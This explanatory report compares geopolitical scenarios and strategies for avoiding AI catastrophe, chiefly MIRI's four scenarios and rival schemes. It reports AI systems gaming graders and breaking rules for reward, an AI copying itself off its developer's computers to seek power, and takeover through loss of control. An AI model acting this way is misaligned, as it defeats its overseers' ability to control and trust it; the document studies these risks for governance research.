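# Geopolitical scenarios and strategic responses to catastrophic and extinction risk from AI

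## The risks, the rivals and the basic terms

Researchers in the governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) study how governments, companies and international bodies could prevent very capable AI systems from causing a global disaster. Some of this research concerns geopolitics. The United States and China might race each other to build such systems, threaten to disable each other's projects, leave development to private companies, or agree to stop. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four such scenarios and list about 400 related research questions. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that began with technical AI safety and turned towards policy and public communication in 2023. They think the present course of AI development is likely to end in catastrophe, though many experts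 rate the danger lower. Their agenda combines analysis with advocacy, as they want states to build the means to halt AI development.

The agenda is mainly concerned with artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far surpasses humans in all strategically relevant activities, including science, economic production and war. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable, with roughly human-level ability across the great majority of intellectual tasks. Barnett and Scher give the example of a system that could replace any human remote worker. Superintelligence remains hypothetical. Whether AGI exists depends partly on the definition, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a few researchers think it already does. "Frontier AI" means the general-purpose systems at or near the state of the art at any given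 time.

### Catastrophe, extinction and the four dangers

Researchers have no common threshold for a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) limits the term to events that affect about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people today, and from which humanity could still recover. An existential risk threatens humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but the term also covers permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Societies can learn from a catastrophe and rebuild, which is impossible after extinction.

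Barnett and Scher judge every strategy against four dangers. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems disempower humanity, and possibly cause its extinction, while pursuing goals people did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control more broadly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording and adds that even an irreversible loss of control could leave people alive but marginalised indefinitely.

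Loss of control would require a system that is able to undermine human oversight, tends to use that ability, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. The tendency could come from misalignment, a mismatch between the goals a system acquires and the ones its developers intended. Training can produce such a mismatch without anyone noticing. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A superintelligent system with a comparable error could be dangerous without being hostile to people, because power, resources and survival help with almost any goal.

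Experts disagree widely about the likelihood of such a catastrophe. Some expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time; others find extinction plausible. The *International AI Safety Report*, using evidence up to December 2025, concluded that existing systems were not capable enough to cause loss of control. Ten months later, Rendall and colleagues cited investigations of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Such rule-breaking is far from disempowering humanity, but it is relevant to whether capable systems would use dangerous abilities if they had them.

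Misuse means that people cause a catastrophe by using AI, and Barnett and Scher include careless as well as malicious use. Biological weapons are the standard example. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is still hard to assess how much the remaining material obstacles would stop a novice.

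AI could lead to war between great powers even if every system did what its owner wanted. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capability is harder to measure than numbers of planes and missiles, so two states could each believe they would win. A state that expected its rival to pull decisively ahead might also strike before that happened. But leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, which makes an attack on the other's data centres a desperate step.

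The fourth danger is lasting authoritarian rule, or "lock-in", in which a regime uses advanced AI to entrench itself so firmly that no opposition can remove it. A would-be dictator at home could also use a monopoly on superintelligence to do this.

Measures that reduce one risk can increase another. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few actors makes terrorism harder but tyranny easier. Barnett and Scher favour a global halt, but concede that even the system for carrying it out could serve authoritarian ends if states designed it badly.

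### What a rival could build, steal or copy

Developers train an AI model by running vast amounts of data through a network of simple processing units and adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. These strengths, called weights, hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without repeating the training. Training takes compute, which means both the specialised chips and the number of operations they perform. It also takes know-how, including what Barnett and Scher call "algorithmic secrets", the techniques and insights that make models significantly more capable.

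A country that wants a frontier model can buy chips and train one for hundreds of millions of dollars, or it can steal the weights. It can also get more out of its own chips by learning a competitor's methods, or use distillation, in which a new model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger one. Proposals to govern AI often start with chips because they are physical objects that a government can try to track and withhold, whereas weights are files and a method can leave a company in an employee's memory. These proposals become less effective if better methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips. By December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, but the *International AI Safety Report* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

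Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and adapt. This helps researchers with small budgets, speakers of less common languages and organisations with sensitive data. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall a model once it is released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of such models as a shared international concern because a release in one country irreversibly spreads the risk to all countries.

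AI may also speed up its own development. If AI systems take over much of AI research, they could produce better systems, which would do the research faster still. Writers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. The version that worries planners most would need only software improvements on existing chips, so it would not have to wait for new factories. In other versions, AI would also design better chips and help manufacture more of them. Rendall and colleagues see an early stage of the loop in the current use of AI coding agents in AI engineering. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that developers now use AI to automate major parts of their internal safety and oversight work. Sceptics doubt that the loop would accelerate so sharply. They also point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement, production and adoption before they change an economy or an army.

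An intelligence explosion matters to states because it might turn a lead of months into a decisive strategic advantage, one so large that no other actor could effectively resist its holder. Analysts disagree about whether any technology could provide such an advantage over a nuclear-armed state. Some fear that superintelligence could find hidden submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and other writers expect espionage to erode any lead quickly.

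Discussions of agreements between states use three further terms. Breakout time is how long an actor would need to reach a forbidden capability once it began trying. It depends on where the actor starts, so a country with a warehouse of chips and a stolen model could break out much sooner than one that must first build a chip factory. Verification means the methods parties use to check each other's compliance, which have to reveal a violation early enough for the others to act before breakout is complete. A warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to change how decision makers see the risk.

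### Governments, companies and chip suppliers

Most of this literature treats the United States and China as the main rivals. Official American statements often support the idea of a race. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Donald Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. American conduct has been less consistent. The government restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but it has repeatedly loosened the restrictions and now allows sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip under certain conditions.

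Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They find little sign of it in what Chinese officials say and do in public, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. Public statements and actions are limited evidence, because a government would have reason to hide such a programme. The doubt still matters, because a country could start a race by acting on the mistaken belief that it is already in one.

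Private companies do most AI development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build systems that outperform humans at most cognitive tasks. Meta and xAI also develop large models in the United States, and in China DeepSeek and Alibaba have become important suppliers of open-weight models. All of these companies depend on advanced chips that few suppliers make, and a large share of the chips come from Taiwan. China and the United States already disagree over Taiwan's status, so competition over AI adds to an existing risk of war.

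Other states matter as hosts of AI projects, as buyers of chips and as possible parties to an agreement. A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Few of these programmes could compete at the frontier today, but a lasting restriction might eventually have to cover all 37 countries.

### Why a rival changes the risk

Suppose country A is six months ahead of country B in building superintelligence. Either can add a year of safety work, which cuts the chance that its system escapes control from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. Suppose also that the first system completed decides the outcome for everybody. These numbers are invented to show the structure of the problem.

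| Country A | Country B | Who finishes first | Chance of an uncontrolled system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the safety work | Does the safety work | A | 2% |
| Does the safety work | Skips it | B | 20% |
| Skips it | Does the safety work | A | 20% |
| Skips it | Skips it | A | 20% |

Without a rival, A would finish a year later but with a much safer system. If B skips the safety work, though, A's caution does not make the world safer, because B's system still poses a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and A loses its lead. If A is careful, B can come first by being careless, but this raises the risk of disaster tenfold, including for its own population. Whether B takes that gamble depends on how bad it thinks life would be under A's dominance.

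This differs from a familiar arms race because the danger is shared. A state may profit if its enemy's missiles fail, but it gains nothing if its enemy loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that each side therefore has reason to give away its solutions to the alignment problem, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The example suggests that this remedy has a limit, because a safety method that B can apply in a week removes the dilemma, but one that still takes a year leaves B with the same temptation as before.

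The example assumes that careful development is slower, that coming first brings a great advantage, and that one failure harms everyone. Anyone who rejects one of these assumptions will see less reason to fear competition. Adding more countries increases the risk, since the least cautious developer may determine the result for all.

### Forecasts, scenarios and strategies

A forecast estimates what will happen, often with a date or a probability, as in "Superintelligence will probably arrive by 2035." A scenario is a coherent course that events might take, such as two governments discovering each other's secret projects and beginning to sabotage them. A strategy sets out what someone should do, for example that the American government should negotiate before that happens.

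Writers often combine scenarios with recommendations. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". To refute it, a critic would have to show that the plan is unworkable or unwise, not just that governments are unlikely to follow it.

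Researchers turn to scenarios because the forecasts disagree so much. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the similar-sounding full automation of labour. Between 2020 and early 2026, the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 to about 2033. Even after months of structured argument in a tournament on existential risks, skilled generalist forecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI.

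Military planners face a similar difficulty, as Sarma and colleagues observe. They prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and its consequences would be grave. Governments have begun to treat AI the same way. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios, grouped by whether technical progress slows, continues or takes off, and includes international cooperation among the uncertainties.

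Even if people agreed on the probability of disaster, that would not settle what to do. A minister who accepts a 20 per cent estimate would still know little about whether a particular treaty or subsidy would reduce the risk. A security official and a venture capitalist who accept the same estimate may also weigh the risk differently against innovation and reach opposite conclusions.

Planners who use scenarios must still judge how likely each one is, because money and attention are limited and they have to choose which futures to prepare for. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that they would not have focused on a scenario they thought very unlikely. They call their four scenarios "illustrative" and expect the actual future to be a mix of them.

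## The scenarios that research agendas use

Barnett and Scher's four scenarios are a coordinated halt, a US national project, a light-touch approach and a threat of sabotage. They differ in who controls advanced AI and in what keeps states from building dangerous systems. Other researchers use different sets of scenarios, which can lead to different advice for planners.

### MIRI's four scenarios

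Barnett and Scher accept that political will for a coordinated halt is too weak today, so they ask governments to build an off switch first. With it, a legitimate authority, such as a coalition of states or the UN Security Council, could stop dangerous AI work worldwide for decades. The switch could have several levels, because human misuse and a rogue AI system may require different measures.

A halt might begin with an emergency, such as an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's computers and tries to gain power. Governments would contain the immediate danger, then pause development for months or years while they set up inspections and institutions. They would then adopt a moratorium lasting years or longer. Governments could also act before any emergency. If American companies were far ahead, the United States could pause alone and use its lead to negotiate. With a small lead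 or none, it would need China to stop at the same time.

The end of a halt is the least developed part of the scenario. Narrow AI systems for medicine and biology could continue, and governments would allow more as understanding improved. Eventually an international project, perhaps modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, might develop advanced AI slowly and cautiously. Barnett and Scher leave most of this to be worked out later and list "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks.

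The US national project starts with measures that many officials already favour, such as export controls on chips and better security at AI companies. The government then takes growing control of domestic AI development by nationalising companies, forming a partnership with them or building its own project. It uses AI systems to automate AI research, reaches superintelligence and gains a decisive strategic advantage. It can then shut down rival projects and may force other countries into an American-led order. Barnett and Scher take the outline from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and consider the scenario extremely dangerous.

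They list seven ways in which the project could fail. The United States could lose its lead, let dangerous capabilities spread, provoke a war, run into the limits of its hardware or software, or build a misaligned system. It could also find that superintelligence does not overcome nuclear deterrence, or govern the result badly, for instance through an authoritarian power grab. As an invented example, if the project had an independent 80 per cent chance of getting past each obstacle, it would have only about a 21 per cent chance of getting past all seven. Real chances would be linked, since a longer lead would also leave more time for safety work. Not every failure would be a catastrophe, since a project that hit a technical limit would waste money but might harm nobody.

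Such a project could still lead to a halt. A government that had brought all domestic AI development into one project would have fewer developers to stop, and could reassign the project's staff to work on the technology for enforcing a moratorium. But the people in charge would first have to notice the danger and then give up power.

The light-touch scenario is closest to the present. Chief executives and boards run frontier development, while the government may require better security and buy AI for military use, much as it buys from defence contractors. China would find this less alarming than an open military project. Barnett and Scher describe three possible endings:

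- American companies help the United States win a decisive strategic advantage, as in the national project but with executives largely in charge.
- Democracies build defences good enough to make other people's AI harmless, an approach known as defensive acceleration.
- The United States and China monitor each other's projects and raise capabilities slowly.

All three endings require alignment to be fairly easy, and Barnett and Scher doubt that it is. They also expect governments to step in once private AI systems can help design new weapons, so they treat the light-touch scenario as temporary.

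A threat of sabotage scenario can develop from either a light-touch or a national project scenario once rivals fear what the leader is building. Rivals might corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, destroy a data centre, though the threat alone could be enough to deter the leader. The arrangement holds only if each state can detect and stop dangerous work within its rival's breakout time. AI projects would therefore need an awkward level of security, strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for foreign governments to monitor the work and interfere with it.

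This scenario has no clear end state either. States could make it more stable by admitting inspectors and dismantling data centres, but they would then have built much of an off switch. Without these measures, two governments that had given up on dominating each other could still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

### How the agenda rates them

Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on the four dangers they want to avoid:

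| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the two researchers' own judgement, based mainly on the descriptions of the scenarios, with no probabilities attached. The table is most useful for showing where they think one danger replaces another. For example, they judge that moving from light-touch to a national project keeps powerful models away from terrorists but makes war and lasting tyranny more likely, and does nothing about loss of control.

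The ratings seem to apply to a halt that governments achieve and maintain. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving one as a separate drawback, which does not raise any of the four ratings. They are less generous to the national project, whose high rating for war reflects the arms race it could set off. A fairer comparison would also rate a halt that many countries ignore.

The column for loss of control depends heavily on the assumption that alignment is difficult. In an appendix, Barnett and Scher name this as a main point on which readers may disagree, and say that being substantially wrong about it would affect their plans. If alignment proved easy, the national project and light-touch scenarios would both look much safer in that column. The halt would keep its advantage on war and misuse, but the delay to AI's benefits would matter more.

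### Schemes built on other assumptions

Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, published a scheme in 2024 with two variables, the difficulty of alignment and the number of years until AI can replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. The scheme includes three strategies. Under cooperative development, states regulate AI and help responsible developers build defensive technology before dangerous systems spread. Strategic advantage resembles the US national project, though a group of allies could also pursue it. A global moratorium resembles the coordinated halt.

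The researchers measure alignment difficulty on a ten-point scale. At levels 1 to 3, existing training methods are enough. Levels 4 to 7 require techniques that are still experimental, and at levels 8 to 10 developers need a fundamentally new approach or cannot succeed at all. In simplified form, the ranking looks like this:

| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
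| Easy | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Hard | Moratorium | Moratorium, especially under 10 years | Cooperative development |

Cooperation works well when there is plenty of time, because regulators can learn and defences can spread. When time is short and alignment is manageable, the researchers worry more that dangerous abilities will reach terrorists or hostile states before cooperation can work, so they favour a national lead. If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins the race to build advanced AI, because nobody could control the system they built.

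The ranking assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the planner has no prior preference among them, which the researchers call unrealistic. Someone who expects a national project to start a war should rate it lower in every cell. The researchers also think a moratorium would be the hardest of the three to bring about, and that a partial one could be worse than none if it slowed only the most careful developers.

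The Convergence scheme also differs from Barnett and Scher's on changing course. In the Convergence scheme, cooperative development leaves the other options open, whereas a national project is hard to reverse because it destroys the trust that a moratorium needs. Barnett and Scher see the same problem but put more hope in a late pivot. Their scheme has no separate category for cooperative development. They treat its main elements, defensive technology and monitored progress, as possible outcomes of the light-touch scenario, which makes an actively regulated world harder to see as an option.

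Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, base their strategy on national security. They reject three existing strategies: a hands-off approach with no restrictions, a voluntary moratorium, and a bid for monopoly through an American Manhattan Project. They map the Manhattan Project's possible outcomes as a tree, which branches on whether rivals disable the project, whether the United States stays ahead of China, whether it keeps control of automated AI research, and whether that research yields superintelligence or a decisive weapon. In this tree, even a project that stays ahead and under control leads to a severe confrontation with Beijing if it produces no such weapon. They expect a Manhattan Project to lead typically to extreme escalation and at worst to human extinction.

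Their alternative, the Multipolar Strategy, combines deterrence, measures to keep AI from terrorists, and investment in national competitiveness. The deterrent is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known version of the sabotage threat. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to give states a reason to accept inspections, and do not intend it to last for decades. They mention "joint off-switches" as one way to make it more stable. This puts their position closer to Barnett and Scher's than it first appears. The moratorium they dismiss is voluntary and has no means of verification, while Barnett and Scher want one that states verify and enforce together.

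RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, July 2025) starts from the arrival of AGI and considers who would benefit. It describes eight scenarios, sorted by how centralised AGI development is and who gains power from it. The names "Cold War 2" and "The New '90s" recall the superpower rivalry and the period of American predominance that followed. In "The Corked Bottle", an AI malfunction leads to a halt, according to RAND's newsletter summary, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025). RAND therefore treats a halt as a possible result of an accident, whereas Barnett and Scher want governments to prepare one.

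*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five scenarios year by year. They differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. In "Plateau", developers run out of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. In one ending, cheap, useful AI spreads at a manageable pace. In the other, a company releases a powerful open-weight model, outsiders strip its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. In "Big AI", a few American companies control systems that everybody depends on. Others cover rivalry between states and a rapid take-off driven by self-improving AI. AI progress did not level off in 2026 as "Plateau" imagined, but the dangers of a powerful open-weight release do not depend on a plateau.

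To build these scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors, kept nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no condition. For instance, AI counts as automating research if agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold. A safety agreement counts only if it is binding and covers at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China. The nine conditions give 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. Because the conditions are defined so precisely, readers can check later which have come true, which is harder with a scenario called "light-touch".

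The team made substantive judgements when it discarded combinations. For example, it ruled out an AI arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would not see enough at stake. As a result, policymakers who use the scenarios will not prepare for a race over more ordinary military or economic uses of AI.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, takes a broader approach. Its main finding is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The risks it lists include attacks by rogue actors and the economic and military decline of countries that adopt AI too slowly. Barnett and Scher's four risks do not include this decline, although a finance or defence minister may care about it more than about any of them.

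The main schemes lead to different questions because they hold different things fixed:

| Scheme | What varies | What stays fixed | Questions that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Scher | Who controls AI and how states restrain it | Alignment is hard, dangerous systems are years or decades away, and defence often fails | How to build a halt or move towards one |
| Convergence Analysis | Alignment difficulty and years remaining | All three strategies are feasible | Which conditions hold and when to switch strategy |
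| Hendrycks and colleagues | National strategy | States put survival first and can sabotage each other | How to keep deterrence stable |
| Pavel and colleagues | Centralisation and who gains power | AGI arrives | Which countries or groups AGI would strengthen |
| Özcan and colleagues | Nine yes-or-no conditions | Which conditions can occur together | Which policies hold up across several futures |

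A researcher using the Convergence scheme will want to measure how hard alignment is, because the strategy depends on the answer. Under Barnett and Scher's scheme, the same researcher might work on chip monitoring, because the difficulty of alignment is already an assumption.

### The same assumptions in two schemes

Under the Convergence scheme, a planner who thinks that alignment is very hard and that AI able to replace any remote worker is less than five years away should favour a moratorium. Barnett and Scher would advise building an off switch immediately and using it. This agreement is weak evidence for a halt, because the planner assumed that alignment is very hard, which makes racing pointless, and Barnett and Scher had already made the same assumption.

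The Convergence researchers think a moratorium would need convincing demonstrations of danger, warning shots and strong verification, and the planner does not have time for these. One remedy they consider is to agree in advance on capabilities that would trigger a halt. Barnett and Scher, by contrast, want the machinery for a halt in place before there is agreement about the danger. They estimate that building it would probably take months or more, even if world leaders and AI companies decided on it tomorrow.

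The advice differs once the planner changes an assumption. With easy alignment and the same short deadline, the Convergence scheme generally favours strategic advantage, which is close to the option that Barnett and Scher call reckless. Their table has no row for easy alignment, so a planner who expected it would have to redo the ratings. With hard alignment but more than 20 years to go, the Convergence scheme favours cooperative development, partly because campaigners for a moratorium might use up their political capital too soon. Barnett and Scher would still want an off switch, because they think it may take decades of research before a halt is worth lifting.

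Hendrycks and colleagues are also pessimistic about control, calling its loss "highly likely and the default" if anyone automates AI research at full speed. Yet they recommend deterrence, because they do not trust states to keep a promise that nobody can verify or enforce. People who agree about alignment can therefore still disagree about a halt. Research on verification might settle that disagreement, but more research on alignment would not.

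### Objections to the scenarios

These schemes are a poor guide to the likelihood of a race or a halt, because their creators chose scenarios partly for usefulness. The Centre for Future Generations left out a world in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because misuse matters more for policy and the team wanted a manageable number of stories, "not because [the scenario] is unlikely". Barnett and Scher mix one future they want with three they fear, and call all four both scenarios and strategies. Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as the existing situation and recommend steps to maintain it.

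Being open about the choice of scenarios does not correct a comparison in which the preferred scenario works as intended and its rivals fail in realistic ways. The usual defence of these choices is therefore reasonable but incomplete. It holds that planners need relevant scenarios rather than a representative sample, and that all these researchers are open about what they chose.

Another fair criticism is that most of the schemes take an American point of view. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND says the key question for its research programme is how the US government should respond. Barnett and Scher write partly for the American national security community, and the only national project among their scenarios is American. China appears mainly as a country that reacts. Even the European scheme, from the Centre for Future Generations, has this bias. It excludes worlds that combine a clear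 front-runner with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. Its definition of a narrow lead includes cases where the American developer trails China, so the rule, read literally, excludes worlds in which a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone else.

Research agendas have good reasons to begin with the United States. Most frontier development takes place there, so American decisions matter most in the short term. Barnett and Scher add that a Chinese victory would be about as bad as an American one, because either country's superintelligence would probably be misaligned. But these reasons do not explain why the agendas have no separate scenario for a Chinese national project, or for a coalition of middle powers that withholds chips or data centres.

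Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts that China is racing raise a related worry that talk of a race could help to start one. China might respond to an American project meant to keep ahead of it, and the Americans could then take that response as proof that they were right. Barnett and Scher accept the first step, warning that a US national project could push China into an arms race.

Others think the rivalry exists regardless of what researchers write. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned with RAND, predicts that the race will intensify as part of a wider contest between the United States and China. One contributor, Sarah Kreps, argues that faster AGI development could make the strategic situation more stable. But the complaint is about American forecasts of a race, so another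 one does little to answer it. Evidence of what the Chinese government is funding and building would be more persuasive.

Scenario work can also give governments reasons not to race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their proposal does not fit neatly into any of MIRI's four scenarios, which suggests that the earlier schemes left out some options.

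The schemes include little about wars that do not begin between great powers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether the catastrophic risk from civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts could come within a factor of ten of the risk from great-power conflict. In one model of how a small war grows, they multiply the rate of such wars by the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, the chance that the fighting escalates, and the chance that attempts to calm it fail.

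AI might make small wars more dangerous without making them more common. Suppose, for illustration, that great powers join 10 per cent of small wars and diplomats defuse 95 per cent of the resulting crises. If AI raised the first figure to 15 per cent and lowered the second to 90, the share of small wars leading to a crisis that diplomats fail to defuse would triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. Faster weapons and convincing fake videos could plausibly have such effects, because leaders would have less time to decide and less reliable information. There were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

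Kempkey and colleagues also think small wars are likely to increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, because fighters learn skills in them that they couldn't learn from a manual. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and investigators have since looked into reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion for drone training. But the attacks had multiplied before those reports appeared, and this evidence concerns human skill rather than advanced AI. The link between small wars and loss of control of AI is more speculative. An army under pressure might deploy a poorly tested system, or a weakened government short of officials might hand decisions to AI.

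The three researchers do not estimate the risk from great-power war, so they cannot say whether the risk from smaller wars is within a factor of ten of it. Their probabilities concern only the direction of an effect, not its size, and their argument depends on capable AI reaching smaller states and armed groups. If it does, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave out some of the actors most likely to use AI recklessly.

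## The questions each scenario raises and what would answer them

Whether any of these strategies would work depends largely on facts that nobody has established, such as how quickly inspectors could find a hidden data centre. Barnett and Scher organise their agenda around such gaps. They list about 400 questions that a planner would have to answer, but they seldom say which answers should change the planner's mind.

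### How the catalogue works

Some of the questions can be answered with a number, such as how many AI chips Chinese factories can produce. Others need a design, such as a chain of command for shutting down AI training in the United States, or a historical comparison, such as how governments have kept former spies from defecting. A few are too broad to be research projects, including how the world could reach a state with no significant yearly risk of human extinction and what is morally good for the universe.

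Barnett and Scher put a star on the questions they think especially important. With their sub-questions, these make up about 40 per cent of the projects, so the stars narrow the list less than a funder might like. Four tags give practical advice:

| Tag | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NC | Not yet concrete enough for a project | How to keep the compute needed for dangerous AI high |
| GOV | Best suited to people inside the US government | Whether a nearby power grid reveals what a data centre is doing |
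| DEV | Best suited to AI developers | Which algorithmic secrets most need protection |
| F | Hard to work on now, perhaps easier later | How to lengthen breakout time during a moratorium |

Many questions about what rivals are doing carry the government tag, so some of the most useful evidence would be secret. Outsiders can still do part of the work. For example, an engineer can study how training affects a data centre's power use, even if only an intelligence agency could measure that use abroad. Developers know their own methods best, but Barnett and Scher point out that outsiders may have better incentives to judge those methods without bias.

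Six of the 18 starred topics bear on all four scenarios: trends in compute, forecasts of AI capabilities, the size of the American lead, the security of algorithmic secrets, plans for an AI emergency, and ways to build a common understanding of the risks. A funder who cannot tell which scenario is coming could start with these. The same finding may support opposite policies, though. If American companies were two years ahead, the United States would have time to pause alone and negotiate, but it might also conclude that it could win a race.

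MIRI's researchers have mostly studied questions about a halt. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* lists work from 2025 and 2026 on covert training across many sites, on countries that refuse to join an agreement, and on whether warning shots would lead to an effective response. It lists nothing devoted to running a national project more safely. Reuel's *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2025), an earlier catalogue, is less tied to a particular strategy. It collects technical problems in deciding where to intervene, judging whether an intervention works, and enforcing it.

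The tests below are inferred from how each scenario is supposed to work, and MIRI has not proposed or endorsed them. An observation is useful only if it is more likely under one answer than under the other. A government that meant to cheat on a treaty would still make friendly speeches, so speeches are weak evidence that it will comply. It would be much less willing to admit inspectors, so admitting them is stronger evidence.

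### What would support a coordinated halt

| Question | Evidence for a halt | Evidence against it | Who could gather it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors detect violations? | In realistic trials they find hidden chips and banned training runs in time to stop them | Test teams regularly hide enough chips for a dangerous project | Intelligence agencies, chipmakers, independent engineers |
| Does dangerous AI still need a lot of compute? | The requirement falls slowly, or stops falling once states restrict research | Small groups repeat frontier results on ordinary hardware | Independent researchers, and developers for unpublished methods |
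| Will states agree? | The United States and China take costly steps together, such as opening data centres to inspectors | Either refuses even cheap steps after a serious AI incident | Diplomats, and researchers who track government conduct |
| Can members keep the authority from abusing its power? | Hostile reviewers find no way for one member to exempt itself or shut down a rival | One member controls the chips, the inspections and the appeals | Lawyers, security engineers, civil liberties groups |

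The first two questions are linked because the compute that a dangerous project needs determines how small a violation inspectors must find. Suppose the world has 10 million advanced AI chips and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them. The missing 100,000 would be too few for a project that needed 200,000 chips, but more than enough for one that needed 20,000. If better methods then cut the requirement to a third every year, the project that needed 20,000 chips would need only about 740 after three years.

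These numbers are invented, and the real decline may be steeper. A December 2025 analysis of "catch-up" progress by the MIRI Technical Governance Team estimated that the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability could fall 60-fold a year, which would cut the 20,000 chips to about 330 in one year. That rate may be too high for a moratorium, because it was measured during open competition and a halt would restrict the research behind such gains. Barnett and Scher suggest that progress could also become harder for rule-breakers as the easy ideas run out, unpublished knowledge moves further ahead of public knowledge, and chips for experiments become scarce.

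If someone could make an existing model dangerous with a little extra training, the compute threshold would be low from the first day of a halt. Tests of the compute question therefore need to cover later adjustments to a model and the compute used to run it (inference), as well as large training runs.

Barnett and Scher consider buy-in from key decision makers the most difficult hurdle. A memo from MIRI, updated in October 2026, collects statements in which Chinese officials and prominent figures express willingness to engage on global AI governance. These statements are weak evidence of support for a halt, because officials risk little by agreeing to talk and the talks could lead to many kinds of agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted a much more demanding agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict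 dangerous research, with verification to make up for the lack of trust. A trial in which either government accepted even one of the draft's intrusive provisions would be more informative than another decade of statements.

Barnett and Scher want a halt to survive changes of government better than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did. Signing an agreement would not show whether it could, and we would find out only after governments had changed.

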